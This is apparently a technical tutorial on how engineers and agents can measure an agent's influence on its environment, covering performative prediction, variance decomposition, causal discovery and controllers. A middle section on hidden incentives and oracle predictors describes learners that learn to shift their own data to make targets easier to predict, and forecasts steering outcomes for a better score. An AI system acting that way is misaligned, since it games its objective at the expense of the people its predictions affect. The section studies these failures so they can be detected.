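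In Chen and Tan (2026), *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, a robot arm learned its geometry from camera images, joint readings and a few measured positions of its tip. It then predicted the tip's position with a median error of 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 millimetres for a calibrated version of the arm's nominal model. The measured positions were necessary because a model can reproduce the images well and still have the wrong joint geometry.

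A robot that sees through a camera has to work out which moving object is itself. According to the survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a humanoid can pick out its own body among several others by finding the one that moves in response to its commands. This is the same test that identifies a controllable variable.

Correcting its body model can also change how an agent interprets old evidence. *Know Your Body* (2026) describes a robot that keeps the outcomes of its earlier actions but revises its record of the conditions in which they occurred. If its gripper turns out to be 2 centimetres longer than it had assumed, the robot still counts a failed grasp as a failure, but records it at a different position.

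### Importance of settings

An engineer can usually change a setting such as the learning rate only between training runs. Importance analysis compares many runs and divides the variance of their scores among the settings. *PED-ANOVA* (2023) sets out the calculation:

1. Find the average score m over all combinations of settings.
2. For each value x of setting d, find the average score f_d(x) over all values of the other settings.
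3. Calculate v_d, the average of (f_d(x) − m)².
4. Divide v_d by v₀, the variance of all the scores. The result is the setting's share.

Suppose an agent's success rate depends on its learning rate and the length of its memory.

| | Short memory | Long memory |
|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 50% | 70% |
| High learning rate | 50% | 30% |

The overall average is 50%. The averages for the two learning rates are 60% and 40%, so v_d is 100 squared points out of a total variance of 200, and the learning rate's share is 50%. Both memory lengths average 50%, so memory length's share is 0. The remaining 50% comes from the interaction between learning rate and memory length. Memory length changes the success rate by 20 points at either learning rate, but an engineer who looked only at single-setting shares would miss this effect.

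With many settings, nobody can try every combination. *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* (2017) describes the usual solution, which is to fit a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to the completed runs and divide the variance of its predictions among the settings. When the grid of combinations is small and nearly complete, the variance can be divided using the runs directly, without a forest. *This is SParTA* (2026) did this for 30 versions of a network that classifies particle-collision data. Depth accounted for 44.4% of the variance in one performance measure, and three other settings for 12.5%, 11% and 4.4%. About 27% was unexplained or due to interactions. These shares are approximate because six of the 36 possible combinations were missing, which left some settings correlated.

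How much a parameter appears to matter also depends on the range of values it can take. *PED-ANOVA* gives the example of the function x₁² + x₂²/10. If both parameters vary evenly from −1 to 1, x₁ accounts for 99% of the variance in the output. If x₂ varies from −10 to 10 instead, x₂ accounts for 99%. An engineer should therefore choose ranges realistic for the task.

A few disastrous runs can also distort the shares. In *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2019), rare combinations with very high errors made every individual setting look unimportant, so the analysis was more useful when it covered only the best-performing combinations. *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (2025) points out that a high share doesn't show whether to raise or lower a setting. The engineer needs the averages from step 2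 to decide that.

### Choosing a method by access

| What the engineer can do | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate derivatives through the network | Backpropagation | Missing saturated parameters and backups |
| Change the weights and measure the reward, but not calculate derivatives | Evolution strategies | Slow learning from scratch, and drift that harms other abilities |
| Remove or replace individual components | Direct interventions, singly and in groups | Too many combinations to test |
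| Move a robot, but not measure its body directly | A self-model with informative movements | Leaving the true body out of the candidate models |
| Change settings between runs | Variance decomposition | Unrealistic ranges and overlooked interactions |

An engineer with full access to the agent can use a gradient to rank billions of weights in one backward pass, then check the highest-ranked ones by changing them directly. Testing a random sample of low-ranked weights, individually and in groups, helps estimate how many important ones the gradient ranked too low.

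## Detecting when an agent's outputs change its later data

Engineers usually know which of an agent's outputs are actions, such as a robot's motor commands or a language model's tool calls. A forecast doesn't normally count as an action, because its only purpose is to be accurate, but it can change the outcome it is later scored against if people act on it. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a navigation forecast that names the fastest route, which then becomes congested because many drivers take it. This differs from self-delusion, where a model treats its own output as evidence about a world that the output hasn't changed.

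### Stable and optimal predictors

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, which is the effect of the intervention do(θ). The model's performative risk is its average error on the data it brings about:

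PR(θ) = E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model best fits the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

*Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) restates one of their examples in terms of loans. Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of applicants and forecasts each applicant's chance of repayment, s. A higher forecast earns a lower interest rate, which makes the loan easier to repay:

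P(repay) = b + 0.25 × (s − 0.5)

Here b is 0.65 in group 1 and 0.35 in group 2. If the bank starts by forecasting 50% for everybody, 65% of group 1 repay. The bank then retrains its model, forecasts 65% for group 1 and lowers that group's interest rates. This raises repayment to 68.75%. After a few more rounds, the forecasts settle at 70% for group 1 and 30% for group 2.

| Forecasts (groups 1 and 2) | Actual repayment | Average squared error |
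|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 65% and 35% | 0.250 |
| 65% and 35% | 68.75% and 31.25% | 0.216 |
| 70% and 30% (stable) | 70% and 30% | 0.210 |
| 80% and 20% (optimal) | 72.5% and 27.5% | 0.205 |

The optimal forecasts are wrong by 7.5 percentage points in each group, yet they have the lowest prediction error because they push repayment rates further from 50%, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. As a result, Group 2 faces higher interest rates and defaults more often. These forecasts are optimal only in terms of prediction error, and a bank that cares about its customers would probably prefer the stable forecasts.

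*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples where the stable model is arbitrarily worse than the optimal one, and others where methods for finding stable points converge to the model with the highest performative risk.

### Separating a forecast's effect from its inputs

Suppose an analyst receives the stable bank's records, in which 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 repaid. The formula above fits them perfectly, but the records would look the same if interest rates made no difference and the groups always repaid at 70% and 30%. If the bank instead forecast 50% for everybody, 65% of group 1 would repay according to the formula, but 70% would repay if interest rates made no difference.

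Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, analyse this problem. They want to know the average outcome for a person with features x if someone sets the forecast to ŷ:

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

They prove that records alone cannot determine this quantity if the forecast is a fixed function of the inputs and nothing else is known about the form of the effect. Each kind of applicant then appears with only one forecast, so the data contain no comparison between different forecasts for the same kind of applicant. Any one of three conditions can solve this problem.

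One way to measure the effect is to randomize the forecasts. If the bank randomly gives each member of group 1 a forecast of 60% or 80%, those given 60% will repay at a rate of 67.5% and those given 80% at a rate of 72.5%. Dividing this 5-point difference by the 20-point gap between forecasts gives 0.25, the true strength of the effect. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation prevents lenders from assigning interest rates at random. Where small random changes to the forecasts are acceptable, they show the effect of similarly small changes to the model.

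A cutoff can take the place of randomness. Suppose every applicant with a score of at least 600 gets the lower rate. Applicants who score 599 and 601 are nearly alike, so a sudden jump in repayment between them is probably an effect of the rate. The estimate applies only near the cutoff, unless the effects of the inputs and the forecast add together. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the usual form of this method assumes that crossing the cutoff fully determines the treatment. That assumption fails if a bank's loan officers can override the score.

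The remaining method works when the forecast depends on the inputs in a more complicated way than the outcome directly does. Suppose the forecast is x² + x, and the direct effect of x on the outcome is linear. Any curve in the outcomes must then come from the forecast. This is the riskiest of the three methods, because a slightly curved direct effect would look like an effect of the forecast.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested random, rounded and more complex forecasts in simulations based on census data, with 200,000 training examples. They trained a second model to predict the outcome from both the inputs and the recorded forecast, then tested it on data from a different forecasting model. With all three kinds of forecast, it predicted as well as a model trained directly on the new data. When the forecasts were a fixed linear function of the inputs, including them made the predictions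 worse, because the second model attributed the inputs' entire effect to the forecast.

The bank can do this analysis only if it stores each forecast with the inputs and the outcome. The analysis also assumes that one person's forecast doesn't affect another person's outcome and that forecasts don't change who applies. Outcomes are missing for rejected applicants, because the bank never learns whether they would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) simulated lending where predictions affected repayment, and learning only from accepted applicants was one of the two worst approaches.

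### Telling a model's influence from ordinary change

If the bank keeps its forecasts from each round of retraining, it may be able to measure its influence without an experiment. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that two rounds are enough when the outcome is a fixed component plus a constant multiple of the forecast. Group 1's forecast rose by 15 points in the first round and 3.75 in the second, and the ratio of the second change to the first is 0.25.

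The calculation fails once the forecasts stop changing. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that the data a stable predictor brings about can't show that it is suboptimal, so a settled model's accuracy is no evidence that it lacks influence. The calculation also fails if outcomes are changing for other reasons. Suppose interest rates have no effect, but an improving economy raises group 1's repayment rate from 65% to 68.75% between rounds. The bank would see the same forecasts and wrongly calculate an influence of 0.25.

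Forcing some of the predictions can help show whether the predictions changed the later data or the data drifted on its own. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, developed a method for streams of incoming cases, such as emails passing through a spam filter. It divides the range of an input into blocks, gives every case in a block the same prediction regardless of what the deployed model would predict, and swaps the blocks' predictions at regular intervals. If a prediction attracts more cases of the same kind, the number of cases will grow in whichever blocks are currently assigned that prediction, whereas ordinary drift would not be expected to follow the schedule of swaps.

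In simulated streams of 100,000 cases, longer intervals between swaps improved detection because the feedback had more time to build up. The false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 20%. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this low, but they set the test's threshold at 1%, so an alarm should be followed by a repeat test before anyone changes the model.

Where predictions affect each case's outcome, a simpler test can run before deployment. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, assign each case one of two predictions by a coin toss and compare the outcomes. If the outcome rates are p₀ and p₁, they estimate the number of cases needed in each group as

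N = 3.84 × [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²] / [2(p₀ − p₁)²]

For repayment rates of 67.5% and 72.5%, this is about 645. A test of that size would detect the effect only about half the time, so the bank should plan for roughly twice as many applicants. It would also have to wait for the loans to run their course, and the method doesn't address that delay. A negative result wouldn't rule out influence either, because a prediction that helps some people and harms others can leave the overall rate unchanged.

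Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the method on records from a fashion website that had placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. Position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014), but they found no effect in the women's data (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the method detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. The study is evidence that the method can work on real records, but it doesn't show that a forecast changed anyone's behaviour, because an item's position is closer to an ordinary action than to a forecast.

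### What strong feedback does to retraining

The bank's retraining settles because each one-point change in the forecast changes repayment by only a quarter of a point. A recommendation system can have much stronger feedback. In Hardt's example, a platform predicts how long people will watch each video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. The average watch time is αf* + βf, where f* is the video's quality and f is the prediction. If β is greater than 1, plain retraining makes the predictions grow without limit.

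Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions, of strength δ, can prevent this. Each round then gives

f_{t+1} = (αf* + βf_t) / (1 + δ)

With β = 1.5 and δ = 1, the distance from the final value shrinks by a quarter each round. The final predictions are proportional to quality, so they rank the videos correctly even though the predicted values are wrong. Hardt concludes that retraining can settle on quality even if clicks depend 90% on a video's ranking and 10% on its quality.

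This ranking result depends on feedback being equally strong for every video. Suppose quality contributes 0.10 to one video's watch time and 0.12 to another's, but the feedback strength β is 0.9 for the first and 0.8 for the second. Without a penalty, their predictions settle at 0.10/(1 − 0.9) = 1.0 and 0.12/(1 − 0.8) = 0.6, so the worse video ranks first. Under Hardt's formulas, which allow for unequal feedback, stable predictions may no longer follow quality when feedback differs between videos. A platform should therefore measure feedback separately for different kinds of content.

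The same analysis covers language models that learn partly from text written by earlier models. If 90% of each new training set comes from the latest model and 10% is fresh human text, the gap between the model and human text shrinks by 10% per round and falls to a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. If developers instead keep all the old data and add the same mixture each round, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds, and takes more than ten billion rounds to fall to a tenth. These calculations assume unlimited data in every round, so they leave out the sampling errors that can make rare words and facts disappear. They therefore don't rule out model collapse, the loss of quality that some researchers expect from this kind of training.

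### Learners that come to exploit their influence

Whether a learner learns to use its influence depends on how it is trained. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this with small simulated tasks in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour. Krueger et al. call an incentive to cause such a shift hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist.

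Their unit test for supervised learning has two targets that vary randomly around 0, so the best prediction for both is 0. But if the prediction for one target exceeds 0.5, the other target stops varying on the next step. If the other target normally has a variance of 1, predicting slightly more than 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces it by 1 on the next step. A learner fails the test if it takes advantage of this.

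Ordinary gradient descent passed the test, because each update reduced only the current error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Its original purpose was to tune the learning rate. But by the time the system compared the copies, some had made their own targets easier to predict, and the system favoured them. Large populations often failed the test, although the error measure had not changed.

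The unit test for reinforcement learning is a prisoner's dilemma that the agent plays against its own previous action, which it can't observe.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current step and lowers the next step's reward by 1. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the agent should have considered only the current reward and defected. With population-based training, agents often cooperated instead. Agents trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also often cooperated, even without a population. In three of five runs, they cooperated on about 80–90% of steps.

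Krueger and colleagues trace the Q-learning result to a correlation between successive actions, which makes the previous action a confounder. An agent that tends to cooperate now probably also cooperated on the previous step. During long runs of the same action, the reward is 0 for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting, so cooperation looks better, although defecting would have brought a higher reward whichever action came before. Confounding reverses the ranking here as it did in the clinic's records. Since the agent cooperates because of this confounding, its cooperation is not evidence that it plans ahead.

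A simulated news recommender gave similar results. Population-based training made the system's predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Among learners with more than 60% accuracy, those trained with population-based training caused more change than equally accurate learners trained without it.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, runs several learners in separate copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. If a learner makes its environment easier to predict, the next learner placed there gets the benefit. Context swapping reduced failures to near the baseline in both unit tests, although agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time with ten learners and very frequent selection. It did not work well in the news recommender. Developers can use the unit tests to compare training methods,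 but they should test context swapping in their own setting before relying on it.

### Would a pure predictor steer events?

The essay *Predictors as Agents* argued that a system trained only to predict could start to behave like an agent. Suppose people in a laboratory read its forecasts, and Bob suspects Alice of plotting against him. If the system predicts that Alice will denounce Bob, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace with her and she supports him. Each forecast is a fixed point, meaning it comes true once people have seen it. The essay claimed that a powerful predictor would choose whichever fixed point gave it the better score.

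Its author later withdrew the argument. Suppose the model gives the quarrel a 70% probability and the reconciliation 30%, and events follow in those proportions. The next training data will then also contain 70% quarrels and 30% reconciliations. Training on it improves the model's description of each but does not increase the share of reconciliations, even if they are easier to predict. The model's bias toward simpler patterns could still favour one fixed point, but training does not search for the fixed point with the best score.

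*Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* shows formally that if training ignores a prediction's effect on outcomes, the only equilibria are fixed points. At the stable bank, for example, ordinary training rejects a forecast of 72% for group 1 because its error on the existing records would be 0.2104, compared with 0.2100 for the current forecast of 70%. This comparison leaves out the forecast's effect on outcomes, which would lower its error to 0.2082 if the bank deployed it.

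The critics are therefore right about training that corrects each prediction against recorded outcomes, but their argument doesn't cover processes that compare models by their results after deployment. Population-based training makes this comparison, and so would evolution strategies that scored each perturbed copy on live users. A bank could make it by accident in an ordinary trial where each of two models sets the rates for half of the applicants. The model that forecasts 80% and 20% would have the lower error, at 0.205 compared with 0.210 for the model with honest forecasts.

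The usual way to reward honest forecasts is a proper scoring rule, such as squared error, which gives an honest forecast the best expected score when the forecast does not influence the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that when forecasts do influence outcomes, the highest-scoring forecast is, under fairly mild conditions, almost surely not a fixed point, meaning a forecast that still matches the forecaster's beliefs once its own influence is taken into account. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, discuss what this means for oracles, AI systems that would only answer questions.

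A model might also steer its later data without any training pressure to do so. Suppose a model has to name the supplier most likely to fail, and it has learned from general text that its developers will then train it on news about whichever supplier it names. News about supplier A is confusing, while news about supplier B is easy to predict. To choose its next word, a language model often has to predict how a longer passage will continue, and it may treat a continuation full of confusing news as implausible. It might therefore name B even though the evidence points to A. This would be a reasoning error, because confusing news is likely to follow if the model names A. Critics reply that gradient descent discourages any habit that makes the immediate prediction worse. That should remove frequent errors, but perhaps not rare ones. Such errors would also have no consistent direction, so selection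 on live results is the more serious concern.

### Knowing about an effect without exploiting it

Engineers often want an agent to know about its influence without using it to improve its score. The bank benefits from knowing that high interest rates cause defaults, but it doesn't want the agent to cause defaults to make them more predictable. Sometimes, though, the influence is the purpose. Krueger and colleagues point out that a collision alarm that works well makes its own predictions false, because drivers brake.

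An agent can separate the two by forecasting the outcome of each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. A forecast of more than 50% for a large outbreak leads the government to impose social distancing, which prevents the outbreak. Any other forecast leads to no distancing and a large outbreak, so no single forecast can be right. This happens because the government's response switches suddenly at 50%. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a review, recounts an older proof that a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome responds continuously to it. Even with the sudden switch, a pair of forecasts can be correct, one predicting a large outbreak without distancing and the other a small outbreak with it.

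The bank could likewise forecast that a member of group 1 has a 72.5% chance of repaying at one interest rate and a 67.5% chance at a higher one. Both numbers stay correct whichever rate it chooses, provided the forecast affects repayment only through the rate. The bank can then choose rates to meet an openly stated goal, such as fewer defaults. To check both forecasts, it has to vary the rate across applicants, since it sees whether each applicant repays at only one rate.

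The bank can also score both models on the same applicants, at rates that neither model set, instead of letting each model set rates for its own applicants. If 70% of group 1 repay at those rates, a forecast of 70% has an error of 0.21 and a forecast of 80% has an error of 0.22, so the more accurate forecast scores better.

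## Checking for effects that the tests missed

When a test finds no effect, either the agent has no influence on the variable or the test missed it. The confidence interval, which gives the range of effects that fit the data, helps distinguish these cases. Suppose an agent acts in 20 randomly chosen trials, does nothing in 20 others, and gets the same average outcome in both. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to +0.6 standard deviations, so a large effect remains possible. With 392 trials of each kind, it would run from −0.14 to +0.14, which leaves only small effects.

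Even a narrow interval covers only the actions, delays and variables in the test, so an effect can escape in other ways too.

### Too few trials

The power of a test is its probability of detecting an effect of a given size. To compare acting with not acting, the agent needs this many trials of each kind:

n = 2(z_α + z_β)² / d²

Here d is the size of the effect in standard deviations, z_α is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power. For an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, n is 2 × 2.8² / 0.04 = 392.

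An agent that tests 100 outcomes needs a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction lowers it from 0.05 to 0.0005, which raises z_α to 3.48 and n to about 930.

| Size of effect (standard deviations) | Trials of each kind, 1 outcome | Trials of each kind, 100 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 150 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 930 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 3,700 |

Testing 100 times as many outcomes takes about 2.4 times as many trials, while finding an effect half as large takes four times as many. So testing too many outcomes is usually better than leaving some out.

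The formula assumes independent trials, but consecutive observations are rarely independent. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) studied how 71 types of corporate action relate to 11 items in the accounts of 2,901 US companies. Its 89,931 company-quarters were equivalent to only 3,645 to 58,452 independent observations, depending on the item, because a company's figures tend to resemble its earlier ones. An agent should likewise count a run of 200 steps as one trial unless it has checked how quickly the correlation between the variable's current and past values fades.

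If a rare effect, such as an accident, has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n. A robot that has broken nothing in 300 trials could still have a 1% chance of breaking something in each trial.

### Effects that arrive after the horizon

Setting the horizon too short generally does more harm than setting it somewhat too long. *TCD-Arena* (Stein, Penzel and colleagues, 2026) simulated systems whose longest delay was three or four steps and ran causal discovery methods on them with different limits on the delay. For PCMCI, an error score based on missing and extra links (0 is perfect) was 0.601 with the correct limit, 0.680 with a limit of five or six steps, and 0.865 with a limit of one or two. Every other method that needed a limit showed the same pattern. Part of the error from short limits is unavoidable, since a method limited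 to two steps can't find a four-step link. The long limits were only slightly too long, so the result doesn't support searching thousands of steps back.

An agent that randomises its actions can find an unknown delay by comparing outcomes lag by lag, as described earlier. Lagged causal discovery is useful when the agent has only records, or when it wants to know whether an effect passed through another variable. Runge, Nowack and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets*, introduced PCMCI, which has two stages:

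1. For each variable, list every variable at every delay up to a maximum as a possible cause. Remove those with no association with it, then those whose association disappears after controlling for the strongest remaining candidate, then for the two strongest, and so on.
2. For each possible link from X, τ steps ago, to Y now, test whether the two are still associated after controlling for the other likely causes of Y and the likely causes of X. Keep the link only if they are.

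Controlling for the causes of X prevents slow drift in the two series from looking like an effect. The first stage keeps the list of controls short, because irrelevant controls make real links harder to detect. Runge and colleagues showed this with 468 months of temperatures from the tropical Pacific, which affect temperatures in British Columbia about two months later. They added an artificial variable that depended on the Pacific temperatures but did not affect those in British Columbia. A test that controlled for the whole past of every variable found the real link in 53% of runs, and in 40% after they added six unrelated variables. PCMCI found it in more than 80%.

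PCMCI depends on several assumptions:

- The records include every common cause of the recorded variables. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, point out that no test of the data can confirm this.
- The maximum delay is at least as long as the longest real one.
- The causal links stay the same throughout the records.
- Each effect takes at least one time step. If an effect takes minutes and the records are daily, cause and effect appear in the same row.
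- Every real link leaves a statistical trace, which is the faithfulness assumption.

Later versions of PCMCI relax some of these assumptions. PCMCI+ allows effects within a time step, and LPCMCI also allows hidden common causes. LPCMCI marks a pair of variables that share a hidden cause, but it doesn't identify the cause. Randomising the agent's actions doesn't remove hidden causes that two outcomes share.

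### Changes that the statistic does not measure

The default statistic in Interventional Boundary Discovery missed variables whose average level changed but whose movements did not. Correlation can also miss effects. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, gives the example of a capacitor, where the current is proportional to how fast the voltage changes. Someone who varies the voltage controls the current completely, but the correlation between the two is exactly 0 over any period in which the voltage ends where it started.

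If the voltage follows a regular wave, a plot of current against voltage traces an ellipse, so a more flexible measure would reveal the connection. If the voltage varies randomly and the readings are too far apart, no statistic can reveal the connection, so the agent has to take readings more often.

A sensible routine compares each variable's average, spread, extremes and step-to-step movement between trials with the action and trials without it. The agent can also train a classifier to tell the two kinds of trial apart. If the classifier beats guessing on new trials, the action changed something. Testing four statistics for each of 100 outcomes raises the number of trials only modestly, from about 930 to about 1,090. Liu and colleagues tried a test that compares whole distributions instead of averages, and its F1 was slightly higher than the default's (0.956 against 0.942).

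### Cancelling effects and the thermostat

Runge and colleagues argue that a finding of no link is more robust than a finding of a link because it rests on weaker assumptions. For example, it does not require the records to include every common cause. It still requires faithfulness, the assumption that causally linked variables are also statistically dependent. Many agents are controllers, which break this assumption.

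A thermostat that keeps a room at a constant temperature heats more when the weather is cold and less when it is warm, so the room temperature hardly changes and appears unrelated to the heating. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) traces this analogy to the economist Milton Friedman, who applied it to a central bank controlling the money supply.

Kennaway simulated a controller of this kind with two equations:

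rate of change of O = k(R − P)

P = O + D

A thermostat adjusts the heating to keep the actual temperature at a target despite changes in the weather. The correlation between heating and temperature was 0.002, and between weather and temperature 0.043. Both are indistinguishable from 0, although heating and weather are the only direct causes of temperature. The correlation between heating and weather was −0.999, although neither acts on the other directly. A longer record would not help, because the thermostat keeps removing the correlation that the test relies on.

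An agent can detect the heating's effect by varying the heating at random instead of following the thermostat's rule. If the random heating varies as much as the weather, the correlation between heating and temperature rises to about 0.71.

Adding random heat while the thermostat is running works less well, because the thermostat corrects for it as it would for any other disturbance. Suppose the thermostat fully corrects any error after one minute, and the agent turns on an extra heater for randomly chosen hours. The room is 1 degree warmer for the first minute and no warmer for the other 59, so the hourly average rises by only 0.017 degrees. To detect the heater's effect, the agent can look at the first minute separately or switch off the thermostat during the test.

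The agent can also check whether something else moved in the opposite direction. Here, the thermostat's heating would fall by 1 degree's worth. Kennaway describes this as a way to discover unknown controllers. The agent disturbs a variable that should clearly respond and, if the variable stays steady, looks for whatever is opposing the disturbance. Surprisingly, a candle next to a thermostat cools the rest of the room, because the thermostat turns down the heating.

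Controllers that other people installed can hide the effects of an agent's actions. Suppose an agent sends more requests to a web service that adds servers whenever responses slow down. Response times stay the same, but the number of servers and the bill go up. An engineer who monitored only response times would conclude that the extra requests had no effect.

Effects can also cancel without a controller. Stein and colleagues simulate a variable that affects another both directly and through a third, and the two effects have opposite signs. An exact balance would be a coincidence, but a near balance is enough to make the total effect too small for a test to detect. Recording the third variable solves this, because nothing cancels the agent's effect on that variable.

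### Untried actions and joint effects

A test provides no direct evidence about actions the agent never took. Suppose a keypad has ten keys and a four-digit code opens a door. An agent that tries 1,000 random codes has less than a 10% chance of finding the right one, so it will probably conclude that the keypad does nothing.

Some effects need two actions together, like the machine that turned on only when all the right objects were on it. A factorial design tests for this by running every combination of settings. With two switches, A and B, there are four combinations:

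| What turns on the light | Neither on | A only | B only | Both on | Effect of A with B off | Average effect of A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both switches | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Exactly one switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The average effect of A is the mean of its effect with B off and its effect with B on. The interaction is its effect with B on minus its effect with B off. In the first row, an agent that changes one switch at a time finds no effect. In the second row, it finds both effects, while an agent that randomises both switches and looks only at averages misses them. An agent that randomises both switches therefore has to calculate the interaction as well as the averages.

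The second pattern also occurs in *A causation coefficient*, where a general sends a one-digit message, 0 or 1, through two lieutenants, one of them a traitor. The general gives them different digits to send a 1 and the same digit to send a 0. Each lieutenant's digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the traitor learns nothing about the message from his own, but the two digits together reveal it.

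Factorial designs also save trials, because every trial provides information about every switch. With five switches, 784 trials are enough to detect an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations for any of them, provided the analysis accounts for the variation that the other switches cause. Testing the switches one at a time against a shared comparison group takes 2,352 trials (six groups of 392). Detecting an interaction of 0.2 standard deviations takes 3,136 trials, four times as many as detecting an average effect of that size.

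Twenty switches have over a million combinations, so the agent can run only some of them. A fractional design tests a balanced subset, but it can't separate some effects. For three switches, it might test A turned on alone, B alone, C alone and all three together. C is then on exactly when A and B have the same setting, so an effect of C looks identical to an interaction between A and B. Random combinations avoid this fixed overlap, but any particular setting of ten switches comes up on average only once in 1,024 trials.

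Ordinary records can be worse than a fractional design for telling the effects of actions apart. In Jonnalagedda and colleagues' data, the median type of action shared its quarter with another in 89% of cases. If two actions always occur together, no analysis can separate their effects.

### Effects on variables that nobody records

If a robot scratches the floor and no sensor registers it, the robot's data contain no evidence of it. To catch such effects, engineers can record more, for example by adding temporary sensors, keeping raw video, or having people inspect the site before and after the robot runs. They should also record outputs that they don't regard as actions, such as forecasts.

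An unrecorded variable can still leave traces if it carries an effect from an action to something the agent does record. To look for one, the agent can:

1. Choose its actions at random.
2. Find trials in which the recorded state and the latest action are the same but an earlier action differs.
3. Test whether later outcomes differ between these trials.

If they do, the recorded state is missing a variable that carries the earlier action's influence. For the agent that posted a letter and got a reply 100 steps later, the missing variable is the letter in transit.

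Outcomes that vary together can suggest how many hidden variables there are. *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (Ried, Eva and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that studies 27 objects it knows only by number. Each object has one of three masses, one of three charges and one of three sizes, none of which the agent observes directly. The agent learns to predict the results of six experiments. Two depend on mass (weighing the object and hitting it), two on charge and two on size.

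The result of weighing an object is enough to predict the result of hitting it, but doesn't help predict how it deflects a compass. The six experiments fall into three pairs like this, which suggests three hidden variables. Ried and colleagues report that agents that had identified such variables did noticeably better with new experiences. Identifying the variables is easier in their task than it would usually be, because results never vary by chance and each experiment depends on only one variable.

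In some systems, the agent can even calculate the hidden variable's value. Butler and colleagues give an example in which X drives Y:

Y_t = 3.7 Y_{t−1}(1 − Y_{t−1} − 0.2 X_{t−1})

If Y goes from 0.5 to 0.703, rearranging the equation gives X_{t−1} = 0.6. But if a faulty reading puts the second value at 0.713, the answer becomes 0.573, so an error of 0.01 in Y produces an error of 0.027 in X. The calculation also requires knowing the equation. Methods that learn the relation from data don't, but they are sensitive to noise, so they work better for machines with steady, predictable behaviour than for customers.

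### Planting effects of known size

Power calculations cover only some of the ways a test can fail. A more complete check is to plant an effect and see whether the whole procedure finds it:

1. Choose a recorded variable that the agent cannot affect, and keep its natural noise.
2. Pick an effect size and a delay, and add the effect to the variable after a randomised action.
3. Run the full procedure with its usual horizon, statistics and correction for multiple tests.
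4. Repeat this a few hundred times and count how often the procedure finds the effect. Do the same with an effect of 0 to measure false alarms.
5. Vary the size and delay to find where detection drops below 80%.

Jonnalagedda and colleagues did this with their company data, without varying the delay. When an action had occurred 200 times, their test detected a planted effect of 0.1 standard deviations in 47% of runs. Detecting it in 80% of runs took about 752 occurrences, and 40 of the 71 types of action had fewer. The standard sample-size formula gives 784 when the comparison group is very large. With no planted effect, the test gave a false positive in 6.4% of runs instead of the intended 5%.

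Experts had also judged which actions directly affect which items in the accounts. The test detected 69% of these expected effects when the action had occurred often enough to meet the planted-effect standard, and 37% when it had not. The experts' judgements may contain errors, but this difference suggests that many of the effects the test missed were real and hard to detect.

Planted effects can make a test look better than it is. Jonnalagedda and colleagues placed theirs at random, but real actions were concentrated in fewer companies, and that concentration lowers power. Placing planted effects after the agent's actual actions would preserve this clustering. Adding an effect to stored data also leaves the sensors and clocks untested. An engineer can test those by wiring a lamp to have a 20% chance of lighting 30 seconds after the robot issues a particular command, then checking whether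 the robot discovers the effect.

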